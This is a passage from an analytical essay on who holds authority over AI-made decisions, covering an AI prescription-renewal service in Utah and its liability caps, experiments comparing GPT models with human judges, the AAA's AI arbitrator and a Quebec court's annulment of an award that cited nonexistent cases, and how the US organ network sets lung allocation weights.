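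The arrangement looks worst on redress for patients. The state preserved their legal remedies, but in its terms of service Doctronic denied that it had a doctor–patient relationship with them or could be held liable for malpractice. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one medicine every month would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200. In its May memorandum, the state asked for the malpractice disclaimer to be removed and for renewals to be exempt from the cap. Jaiswal and colleagues, whose commentary appeared on 31 August, still describe terms that cap damages and require patients to resolve disputes through individual arbitration.

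Doctronic has malpractice insurance, which eMarketer, citing Politico, said holds the AI to the same standard as a human doctor. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company owes, so if a court upheld the $200 cap, the insurer would owe no more than $200. It is uncertain whether a court would uphold the cap. Stanford's Michelle Mello says the courts haven't worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because no one has brought them one. Until the courts decide, injured patients bear their own losses and the cost of suing to find out who is liable.

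### Whether a clinician has to own the risk

Parsons and Rodman argued in October 2026 that only a clinician with a stake in the outcome can take responsibility for the risk of a medical decision. Their argument has some merit. A doctor who renews a medicine risks her licence and reputation, and may have to face a patient she has harmed. An AI has nothing comparable to lose, and a company can treat injuries as a business expense.

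The doctor's stake gives her a reason to be careful, but being careful helps only if she can tell which renewals are wrong. Her stake also gives the patient a particular person who accepts responsibility, which is harder to replace. An apology from a company representative who had no part in the decision isn't the same as one from the doctor who made it, and some patients will care more about that difference than about money.

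But owning a risk requires some control over it. Suppose Doctronic put one doctor's name on 1,000 renewals a month and made her personally liable for all of them. Checking each for three minutes would take her 50 hours. If the company paid her for only five hours, she would have 18 seconds per renewal and almost no way to protect her patients or herself.

She would be a "moral crumple zone", like the captain of the USS John S. McCain. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made mistakes, but the automation had helped put them in a situation they weren't prepared for.

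In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, an interview study, a psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation "because I am the clinician of record". Utah's promise not to discipline named prescribers protects them from this kind of blame, and it would be unfair to punish them for decisions they never saw. But the promise covers only clinicians who work for Doctronic. It doesn't cover the pharmacist who fills the prescription, although Doctronic's proposal describes her as an extra layer of oversight. She knows that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor, but she may have no more information about the patient's kidneys than the AI has. A patient who misunderstood one of the AI's questions could also be blamed.

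Parsons and Rodman's view is therefore most convincing when the clinician knows the patient, has time to think and can refuse. It doesn't justify putting a doctor's name on decisions she doesn't really make.

### Whether a company can answer instead

The alternative is to hold the company responsible. Under strict liability, Doctronic would have to pay for harm its system caused even if the patient couldn't show that anyone had been careless. Compulsory insurance would cover those payments up to the policy's limit if the company went bankrupt.

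Liability also affects how safe a company makes its system. Suppose one renewal in 20,000 causes an injury worth $50,000. A company that pays in full has an expected cost of $2.50 per renewal. If checking recent blood tests would halve the risk for $1 per renewal, the company would add the check because it reduces the expected cost by $1.25. If damages are capped at $200, the expected cost is only one cent per renewal. The check would then save the company half a cent, so it has no financial reason to add it. Full liability gives the company a financial stake in safety, and unlike the doctor with 18 seconds, the company can change the system.

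Courts can hold a company responsible for what its AI tells people even if no human approved it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him, without any employee approving the answer, that he could claim the discount after travelling. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

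The case was an easy one, though. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and his loss was mostly the difference between two fares. The tribunal also relied on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care, not on strict liability, and its decision doesn't bind other courts. A patient who has a stroke after an AI renews her medicine would have to show that the renewal caused it, when her age or illness might have done so anyway. She would have to show this even under strict liability, which only removes the need to prove carelessness.

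Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any claims about AI prescribing. An insurer might therefore charge a careful company about as much as a careless one at first, which would weaken the incentive that liability is meant to create. More claims would fix this over time, but forcing patients into individual arbitration can keep claims out of public view.

For routine renewals, these problems seem easier to solve than giving a doctor enough time to check every case. A fully liable and insured company could compensate an injured patient at least as well as an individual doctor, and its logs could help explain what happened. Utah hasn't yet tested that arrangement. It has released the named prescriber from discipline without first making sure that Doctronic would pay in full, and it has excused the company from keeping the medical record that a patient would want when trying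 to prove her case.

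## Judges and arbitrators

A patient with a claim against Doctronic may have to take it to arbitration, where a private decision-maker appointed under a contract rules on the dispute instead of a judge. Part of her case would depend on the law, and AI can now apply some legal rules more reliably than judges do. But judges and arbitrators also make rulings that bind people who think the ruling is wrong, and the state will make the loser comply. Estlund's point that being right doesn't give someone authority over others therefore applies to an accurate machine too.

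### A war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had designed that experiment for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, using a real war-crimes case from an international tribunal and fictitious briefs on one easily understood point of law. They made the defendant more or less sympathetic, which has no legal relevance, and made the lower court's decision agree or conflict with a weak precedent on the same point. Each judge had 55 minutes and received one of the four resulting versions.

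The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants, while the precedent made no detectable difference. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. With only about eight judges per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't. Law students had decided the same way on the same test, while judges had done the reverse. Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success.

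### A car accident and a cap on damages

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same two researchers tested GPT-5 on a civil case that Klerman and Spamann had already put to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). A driver injures a friend he is giving a lift. The accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, both friends live in the other state, and the passenger sues in Wyoming or South Dakota. Only one of the two laws, that of the accident state or that of the home state, caps her damages, so the court has to choose which to apply.

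Where she sues determines how the court should choose which state's law to apply. One court follows an old rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The other follows a modern standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which here points to the state where both friends live. If the accident happened in the state with the cap, the old rule limits her damages, while the modern standard gives her full compensation. The researchers also varied which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

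GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* In a passage quoted on Hacker News, *Silicon Formalism* defines an error narrowly, as "a departure from the law", and adds that such departures aren't always lawless. A standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be exercising it. That explanation is weaker under the old rule, which leaves judges little to decide once they know where the cars crashed.

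The 52% score is also weaker evidence about the judges' legal ability than it seems, because it doesn't distinguish confused judges from judges who consistently prefer to compensate injured people. The judges could cap damages or award them in full, and the study was designed so that each was correct in about half the cases. Judges who guessed at random would be right about half the time. So would judges who ignored the law and awarded full damages in 80% of cases. They would be right in 80% of the cases where the law required full damages and 20% of the cases where it required the cap, which averages 50%.

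There is some evidence of such a preference. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. The judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. But Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, noted that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow the old rule, which a wish to compensate the passenger doesn't obviously explain.

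### Whether the judges' departures are worth keeping

Posner and Saran suggest that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. This is plainly true of some cases. If a sign bans vehicles from a park, a sensible judge won't fine an ambulance driver who drove in to reach a man having a heart attack.

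The ambulance judge, though, can write that the ban was meant to keep the park safe and quiet, and a higher court can decide whether she is right. In the war-crimes experiment, judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. Perhaps the judges didn't notice that sympathy had influenced them, or noticed and knew they couldn't defend it. Either way, a less appealing defendant couldn't find out why he lost, so he couldn't challenge the reason on appeal. Nothing seems to be lost if a machine ignores sympathy in such a case.

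The judges in the accident case have a better defence, because full compensation for an injured passenger is a reasonable aim and they pursued it whether or not they had reason to like her. But a legislature had enacted the cap, presumably after hearing the argument for full compensation, and a judge who quietly ignores it is deciding a question that voters gave to the legislature. Some departures were probably just mistakes. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that judges in this experiment occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

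Posner and Saran also argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. This assumes that professionals are better than students at the task being tested, which is what the argument needs to show. Professionals are surely better at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying, but they may not be better at ignoring a defendant's irrelevant characteristics. Posner and Saran conclude that whether GPT-4o was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

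So the experiments support keeping the power to depart from a rule, but they don't show that these judges used it well. A court could keep that power and still use AI for most of the legal analysis. The AI would apply the rule and flag any case where the result seemed to defeat the rule's purpose. A judge would then decide openly whether to make an exception.

Even under this arrangement, someone would need to choose the AI, and models can differ widely when the law doesn't dictate an answer. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked various models whether a company should break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than keeping its promise. Given identical cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100% of the time. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend breaking it and others less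 likely. Rizner works for a company that sells legal AI, but the gap is too wide to dismiss for that reason. A court that picks one of these models is choosing a view about how binding promises are, which is part of setting goals.

### An arbitrator that drafts its own awards

Arbitration is further along than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest private provider of dispute resolution, opened what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It handles cases with two parties and no hearing, in which the decision depends entirely on documents. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) and a later announcement describe the procedure:

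1. Both parties opt in. If either declines, the case goes through ordinary arbitration.
2. The parties submit their documents, and the AI sets out its understanding of what each side is claiming.
3. Each party checks that account and confirms that it is right.
4. The AI analyses the dispute and drafts an award, which is an arbitrator's binding decision, with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the draft, revises them if necessary, and signs the final award.

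The AAA trained the system on about 1,400 of its documents-only cases, then refined it with examples labelled by experts. Law360 (2025) reported that the AAA expects the system to cut the time a case takes by at least 20% to 25% and the cost by at least 35%.

The third step makes good use of what the parties know. A builder knows whether the AI has confused the March invoice with the April one, and he has every reason to say so if the mistake would cost him money. His opponent has the same reason to catch mistakes in the builder's favor. Neither needs to be better than the AI at contract law, because each is checking facts about his own case. Mistakes that hurt neither party, or that neither notices, will still get through.

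It is less clear what the human arbitrator adds at the end. The obvious measure is how often she changes the draft, but the American Arbitration Association's announcements don't include that figure. *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes her as revising the draft "as needed", which could mean half of all drafts or almost none. Even a published rate wouldn't show how carefully she reviews the drafts, just as counting overrides can't show whether a loan officer reads the files.

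The AAA could have a second arbitrator decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's draft. If the signed awards matched the AI's drafts much more closely than they matched these independent decisions, the first arbitrators would probably be deferring to the AI. That wouldn't prove the awards were wrong, since the AI might be better than both arbitrators. But the parties were told that a person would exercise judgment on their case, and the comparison would help show whether a person had done so.

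### The award that a Quebec court set aside

The Quebec Superior Court has already dealt with an arbitrator who apparently did not do this, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a company that provides residential care in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health agency for places it said it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The agency refused to pay in 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or the association representing it had 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but the association gave notice nearly three years later. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

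The arbitrator cited three court decisions and an arbitral award that don't exist, along with an article that nobody could find, to support his view that such contractual deadlines are valid. His own analysis relied on no other authorities, and he cited real ones only when summarising the parties' arguments. A real decision has a reference number similar to the missing award's, but it concerned a deadline set by statute, so it didn't support his view.

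In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Quebec judges can overturn an award only on a short list of grounds, which doesn't include misreading the law or using AI. Sheehan relied on the ground that the arbitrator hadn't followed the agreed procedure. The parties had agreed that a person they jointly picked from a list of ten would decide their dispute, and he held that deciding it included writing the reasons. Earlier Quebec judges had observed that a decision-maker often discovers her first impression was wrong only when she tries to justify it on paper.

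An arbitrator may use research assistants, clerks and translators as long as he remains responsible for the reasoning. Sheehan inferred from the fake citations that this arbitrator had probably handed the reasoning to an AI and failed to check the result. No expert testified that AI had written the award, but in a civil case the judge needed only to find it more likely than not.

An award can be void even if its outcome is correct. Osman and the association had also argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, but Sheehan rejected that argument. Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar clause with a 120-day limit. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that the award was set aside even though the deadline was valid. The next arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again.

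Accuracy still mattered. Sheehan asked whether the breach was serious and whether it could have affected the outcome, and concluded that it probably had. If the arbitrator had looked up his authorities and found nothing, he might have changed his mind, and another arbitrator had decided a similar dispute differently. Sheehan added that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly, or on a minor point. His reasoning is therefore partly constitutive, because the parties were owed a decision by the person they chose, and partly instrumental, because that person might have decided better if he had done the work.

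This appears to be the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Other courts may follow the decision, since the ground Sheehan used closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards across borders. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* reports that an American court dismissed a petition raising a similar complaint, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, because it lacked jurisdiction.

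The decision protects parties less than it seems to, because it depended on the AI making obvious mistakes. An arbitrator who had a better model write the whole award and signed it unread would have delegated just as much, but if every citation were real, the losing party would never know. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect over-reliance without hallucinated cases to reveal it. One answer is to keep the AI's draft, the arbitrator's changes and a record of which documents the arbitrator opened, and to let a court see them if a party objects. The AAA could do this easily, because its arbitrators work on its own platform.

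### What people think of AI judges

Courts often defend human judging by appealing to public confidence. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI to help with parts of an election case. The appeals court warned that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgment to AI (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Sheehan also listed public trust among his reasons for caution.

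These are claims about perceived legitimacy, so experiments can test them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. They rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. In some conditions, people rated an AI proceeding as at least as fair as a human one.

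Participants seemed to prefer a human mostly because they doubted that the AI would get the right answer and consider the case thoroughly, rather than because they thought a machine couldn't understand their side of the story. Those doubts could fade as people learn how well AI performs, or grow if they keep reading about AI inventing cases. The disputes were also imaginary, and someone about to lose her home might care more about facing a person.

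Perceived legitimacy matters in practice, partly because people are more willing to obey courts they consider fair. But a court can protect it by hiding what it does. According to surveys that Posner mentions, most federal judges already use AI in some way, and he expects them to rely on it more without always admitting it. If a judge secretly signs an opinion she hasn't read, public confidence stays high until somebody finds out, even though the parties never received her decision. That wrong concerns normative legitimacy, which surveys of public confidence don't measure.

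Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in September 2026 that address judges' secret use of AI. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) explains that judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to assess evidence, reason about the law, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. The guidelines followed a newspaper report in March that a Quebec judge had issued a decision citing fake cases.

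### Whether anyone has a right to a human judge

Rules like Quebec's show that a judge shouldn't pass her work to a machine without permission, but not that a legislature would be wrong to assign the work to a machine. The Canadian Judicial Council, which Sheehan quotes, forbids judges to delegate decisions to a computer program or to an assistant, however capable. A law clerk who wrote better judgments than her judge would be just as unauthorised as an AI, because neither is the appointed judge.

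A right to a human decision needs a stronger argument. One candidate is that anyone who judges others should also be subject to judgment. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation* attributes a version of this idea to Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. A judge who sends people to prison is bound by the same criminal law and could in principle be imprisoned too, while an AI can't be. This argument is persuasive for criminal punishment, and it helps explain why many countries use juries. It is much less persuasive for a contract dispute between a care provider and a health agency, because no arbitrator expects to be a party to one.

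Grimmelman and colleagues argue that a court's power is legitimate partly because judges work from the legal sources to a conclusion, and that a persuasive opinion used to be decent evidence that a judge had done so. A language model can write a persuasive opinion without going through that process. They also show that small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer, so an opinion may read well and still depend on how the prompt happened to be worded. They take no position on whether judging needs moral faculties that machines lack.

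Posner also objects that the reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its decision. The same is true of people, as the war-crimes experiment suggests, since the judges' reasons didn't mention sympathy. GPT-5's consistency in the accident case also shows that not every model is unstable on every task. The argument justifies testing an AI judge thoroughly, by rewording the same dispute many times and comparing the answers, but not rejecting one that passes.

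*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, examines the main arguments for a general right to have a human decide one's case and finds that none supports it. Machines may be more accurate than humans. Many human decisions already give people little chance to take part or hear reasons, and a machine-based procedure can include both. Human officials also rely on generalisations about groups, so the objection to being treated as a statistic applies to them too. Huq also rejects an argument based on harm to people outside the case. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A machine is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 30% of the defendants it gives a 30% risk of missing trial do miss it.

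Huq's proposal works well for bail, where officials make predictions they can later check. It works less well for deciding whether a cap on damages should apply to a case its drafters never imagined, because no later event shows which answer was right. In such cases a legal system needs someone whose answer counts because of the office she holds, and who can lose that office if she abuses it. Posner seems to have this in mind when he says of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People could argue about an AI's decision too, but they couldn't vote the AI out, impeach it or ask what it had been thinking, so they would have to hold the officials who installed it to account.

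That leaves a fairly narrow case for human judges, strongest for criminal punishment and for unsettled questions of law, where a ruling will also govern later cases. For routine disputes under clear rules, a legislature could probably authorise an AI to decide first, as long as the loser could take the case to a judge with the time and power to reconsider it. Article 22 of the GDPR takes a similar approach to automated decisions based on a contract.

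### When the parties agree to a machine

The parties to an arbitration authorise the decision-maker themselves, so a legislature doesn't need to authorise each one. Sheehan's reasoning protects their choice of arbitrator, so it would seem to protect a choice of AI as well. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* concludes that the parties may give some or all of the arbitrator's power to an AI, although the arbitrator can't hand over that power himself.

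Using an AI arbitrator seems fine for two construction companies disputing an invoice. They know what the case is worth, they can compare the AI's price and speed with the ordinary procedure, and either can refuse. If they choose an AI with no human review, it isn't obvious who else should object. They could reasonably do without the safeguard of a human signing the award, which the AAA requires, although some courts might hesitate to enforce the result.

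Consent is much weaker when it comes from a clause in standard terms. A patient who clicks "agree" to renew a $4 prescription isn't thinking about who would hear her claim if she had a stroke. The company that writes the clause can consider this carefully and, given how much models differed in Rizner and Krzus's contract cases, could test several on typical disputes and name the one that most often ruled in its favor. The patient would have agreed to that model without knowing the test results. An independent body could choose the model instead, or the law could require a new choice after the dispute arises.

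Arbitration Matters points out that if both parties asked for an AI to decide their dispute, they would have very little room to get its award annulled. Using the AI would no longer breach the agreed procedure, and courts can't review an award simply because it is wrong. A mistaken AI award could therefore be harder to undo than a mistaken court judgment, which the loser can usually appeal. Where the law allows it, parties can write a right of appeal to a human arbitrator into the contract, but they have to think of it in advance.

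Some disputes can't be taken out of court just because the parties agree. Quebec doesn't allow arbitration of family matters or of a person's legal status, whoever the arbitrator is. In criminal cases, the Canadian Charter guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and an accused person's agreement to an AI judge might mean little. Someone in jail who can see an AI tomorrow or a human judge in six months formally has a choice, but most people would take the AI whatever they thought of it.

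## Setting the weights for donated organs

Somebody has to choose one rule for the whole organ waiting list, and some patients who die under it would have lived under a different one. Two companies can choose how to settle their own dispute, and a screening programme could let each woman set her own threshold for recall, but patients waiting for an organ can't each have their own rule, because a lung that goes to one of them can't go to anyone else.

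In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), set up under a 1984 law, sets the weights used to allocate donated organs. Its committees draft the rules and its board approves them, under the supervision of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency. In March 2023 the network began ranking lung patients with a points formula, the Composite Allocation Score.

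### How the lung score works

The old system sorted patients into 36 groups by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranked them within each group. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for the board's vote, explains that because the groups had hard boundaries, a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could lose to a much healthier one at 249. Under the new system, each patient gets points for every factor, and the lungs go first to the patient with the highest total.

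Two of the factors are forecasts. One statistical model uses facts such as a patient's age, her need for oxygen and how far she can walk in six minutes to predict how long she would live over the next year without a transplant. Another predicts how long she would live over the five years after one. The other factors cover patients whose biology makes a match hard to find, children, people who once donated an organ themselves, and distance. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and a revised set, which took effect in May 2026:

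| Factor | Original share of points | Share since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 25% | 23.61% |
| Survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15% | 14.17% |
| Under 18 | 20% | 18.89% |
| Past living donor | 5% | 4.72% |
| Closeness to the donor | 10% | 15% |

The formulas that turn the two forecasts into points are now:

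urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

survival points = 23.61 × s/1826

Here d is the number of days the patient would probably live in the next year without a transplant, and s is the number she would probably live in the five years after one. Survival points rise in a straight line with s, but urgency points rise along a steep curve as d falls. A patient who would probably live for half the year gets only 3.9 urgency points, a sixth of the maximum. Only patients likely to die within a few months get high urgency scores. A straight line would rank patients differently with the same weights, so choosing the shape of the curve is a value judgment too.

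The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early results under the new score show more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. These results come mostly from comparisons over time, so other changes in transplant medicine may explain part of the improvement.

### Same forecasts, different winner

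Suppose two patients need the same lungs and the formula considers only urgency and expected benefit, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient A scores 0.9 for urgency and 0.5 for benefit. Patient B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, A leads by 0.70 to 0.65. If urgency has a weight of 0.3 and benefit 0.7, B leads by 0.71 to 0.62.

The ranking switches when urgency has a weight of 3/7, or about 43%. If a better model put A's benefit at 0.6, the switching point would fall to 33%. Under a rule that gives urgency 40%, the lungs would then go to A instead of B, so better prediction can change who lives. But it can't determine whether 40% was the right weight, just as later tests can't determine the right threshold for recalling women after a mammogram.

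### How the network chose its numbers

The network first worked out what weights the old system implied, which it had never done before. Miller and Alcorn report that for lungs from adult donors, closeness to the donor accounted for 81% of a patient's priority, and medical need and expected survival together accounted for only 10%.

It then asked people what they wanted, using a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare the factors two at a time and judge which matters more, and by how much. Suppose someone thinks urgency matters twice as much as survival, survival three times as much as distance, and urgency four times as much as distance. These answers don't quite fit together, because the first two imply that urgency matters six times as much as distance. The method looks for the weights that fit best. With three factors, it multiplies each factor's ratios and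 takes the cube root:

- urgency: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- survival: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14
- distance: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 56%, 32% and 12%.

The lung exercise ran in the summer of 2020 and compared six factors in 15 pairs. Anyone could volunteer, but only 196 people did. According to OPTN (2020), 44% of them worked at transplant hospitals, 31% (about 60 people) were patients, and 9% worked for the organisations that recover organs from donors. Participants generally put children, survival and hard-to-match patients ahead of efficiency. Staff of the organ recovery organisations, who have to arrange the flights, ranked efficiency higher.

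The lung committee treated these answers as advice. According to OPTN minutes, its members did the exercise themselves, compared their weights with the public's and the old system's, and then did the exercise again. Researchers then simulated ten sets of weights in two rounds, with the weight on efficiency ranging from 6% to 40% in the first. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning to map the trade-offs and found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30% would not help them any further. After a public comment period, the board voted in December 2021. The original weights in the table match one of the ten simulated sets.

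Participants' written comments had a more traceable effect than their rankings. The committee had planned to count only the first year of survival after a transplant, but some participants objected that this was too short to capture what mattered. The statisticians established that a model could forecast five-year survival about as reliably, so the committee switched to that.

### Unstable answers

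A survey like this assumes that people have settled views to report. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested that assumption. They asked participants the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, though some were much steadier than others. Participants changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult.

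Inconsistent answers distort a group average less than one might expect. Suppose 60% of people usually favour the younger of two patients, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 15% of the time. A survey would then show about 57% favouring the younger patient, which is a slightly smaller majority. Random changes like these push the weights towards equality, and they matter more for a system that learns one person's values from one session. Changes don't cancel out if something sways everyone the same way, such as a news story about a dying child.

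A points formula also assumes that people trade one factor against another at a steady rate. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how they would choose which patient gets a kidney. Many used shortcuts instead of weighing everything, and some changed their minds or were unsure of their answers. Someone might favour a parent of young children only when two patients are about equally sick. A fixed number of points for parenthood would misrepresent that view, because the points would count in every case. Twenty interviews can't show how common such rules are, but they show that a formula can fit most of a person's answers and still get her reasoning wrong.

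The pairwise exercise has another weakness, which more participants wouldn't fix. Nobody can say whether urgency matters more than distance without knowing how much urgency and how much distance. A day's difference in life expectancy might matter less than a 1,000-mile flight, while a year's difference might matter much more. The formula's curves, which the committee chose, determine how much each difference counts.

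### Five more points for distance

The curves became important when the network changed its weights. In 2025 HRSA reported that organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of sequence, skipping patients at the top of the list, and that this rise had coincided with the new score. Skipping patients reduces the score's influence on who receives lungs. One suspected cause was that the patients at the top of the list were now spread across many distant hospitals, which made lungs harder to place.

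HRSA had already halted the same reform for other organs. According to OPTN (2025) minutes, it paused all new work on points-based scores from 1 July 2025 until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence offers. This stopped work on the liver score and the kidney score, for which OPTN (2022) had collected pairwise judgments from 431 people. *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* (Lynch, 2025) gives the main reason as limited money and more urgent safety work. The network would also need a plan to fix the problem in lungs before restarting. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed the pause, and the board's August agenda (OPTN, 2026) has no item on ending it. Kidneys and livers are therefore still allocated under older rules that rely on fixed categories.

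On 20 November 2025 the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. According to OPTN minutes, the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with any change at that time because out-of-sequence offers were already falling. But it agreed, by nine votes with three abstentions, that 15% was the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. Hurried modelling suggested that more patients would die waiting if the weight went above 15%. Some board members worried that organisations were behaving better only because HRSA was watching them.

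The five-point change had a larger effect because the board also replaced the curve for distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 nautical miles away. Now she gets nine fewer. Suppose the nearer patient would almost certainly survive the next year without a transplant, and the two are otherwise alike. The farther patient used to rank first if she would probably live less than about 275 days without one, but now she must be likely to live less than about 102.

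Hardly any patients could have worked this out from the change in weights, and the public had no chance to comment before the vote. The network invited comments in 2026, on the page for OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. A recipient who had nearly died while waiting wrote that patients like him would die under the new weights. Neeraj Sinha, a doctor, suggested instead taking the five points from children, who he thinks would still outrank any adult. He also pointed out that the network took almost six months to introduce its emergency measure, long enough to have consulted people first. The ISHLT (2026), the main professional society for heart and lung transplants, strongly opposed the change, citing a lack of evidence.

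The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* accuses the board of ignoring the committee's unanimous opposition. That is slightly overstated, because the committee's vote was conditional, but the board did overrule the people who knew most about lung transplants. Whether it was wrong depends partly on the factual question of how many lungs would have gone out of sequence under the old weights. It also depends on how many extra deaths among distant patients would be acceptable so that other patients' places on the list are respected.

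### Britain's liver score and younger patients

The people a formula ranks may notice problems that its designers missed. Since 2018, Britain's transplant service has offered most livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The score counts survival only over the next five years. A 30-year-old might live 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.6 with one, while a 62-year-old might live 2.0 without and 4.2 with. The older patient would gain 2.2 years and the younger one 1.1, so the liver would go to the older patient. If the younger patient would live for decades with a new liver, the score leaves out nearly all of her gain.

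In 2023, the *Financial Times* reported that a young woman with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, and those close to her, had questioned how the score treated patients like her. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 couldn't score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In *Does the UK's Liver Transplant Matching Algorithm Systematically Exclude Younger Patients?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and colleagues traced much of the problem to the five-year limit. Nothing suggests that the designers wanted to penalise young adults, and the limit has a practical defence, because longer-range forecasts are less reliable.

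Doctors also found a technical error in the same score. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues described implausible results in which having liver cancer could improve a patient's predicted survival. A better model would remove this error and predict survival over the five years more accurately, but it would still leave out the rest of a young patient's life.

The American lung score also stops counting at five years, yet two transplant doctors in Florida complained to the network that it disadvantages older patients, whose predicted survival is shorter. Both complaints may be accurate about what the formulas do, but someone has to decide how much a patient's age should matter before judging whether either effect is unjust. Patients can't settle that question just because they are affected, since older and younger patients have opposite interests. But they can make sure that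 whoever decides knows how the formula affects them.

### Who may set the weights

One argument is that setting the weights needs democratic authorisation, because they determine who gets a scarce public resource. By Estlund's reasoning, knowing more about lungs gives a committee no right to impose its view of how a child's life compares with an adult's. So the choice belongs to people the public can vote out, or to a body that answers to them.

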